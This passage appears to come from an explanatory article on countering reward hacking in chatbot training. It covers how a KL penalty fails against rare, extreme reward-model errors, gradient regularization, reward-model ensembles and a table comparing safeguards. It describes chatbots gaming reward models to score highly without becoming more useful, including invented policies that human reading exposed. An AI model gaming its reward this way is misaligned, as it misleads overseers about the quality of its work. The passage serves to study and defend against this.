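The penalty can also fail when a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose a worthless answer scores a million points and the original chatbot gives it once in a billion times. Training that raises the rate to once in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high reward this way without becoming more useful. The reward models examined in the paper didn't seem to make such extreme errors, so the result is mainly a warning about future ones.

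Other limits may work better than a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model sharply changes its score. The method did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments, but the experiments don't show that it prevents a model from settling on an answer that the reward model consistently overrates.

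### Costs and strength of evidence

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | A separate measurement | Controlled studies in medicine and AI training; audit comparisons in schools |
| Random audits | Reviewers' time | A related AI training experiment; otherwise mostly reasoning |
| Long holdouts | Maintaining two versions | Randomized tests, mostly known from companies' own accounts |
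| Quality and survey signals | Raters, surveys and some early engagement | Company experiments for quality ratings; weaker for surveys |
| Paired measures | Little money, but some foresight | Mostly advice |
| Reviewers who can block a release | Delays | Mostly advice |
| Reward-model ensembles | More computing | Controlled experiments, which show a partial benefit |
| Limits on movement | Slower or smaller improvement | Controlled experiments with mixed results |

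A check that uses more computing power isn't necessarily better. Eisenstein and colleagues got the best results from reward models trained separately from the start, which takes a lot of computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because their members share most of their parameters, but this also makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes. For their longest runs, Liu and colleagues used 32 processors to train the chatbot and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. A person could read 100 answers in five hours, at three minutes each, and reading was what exposed the invented policies.
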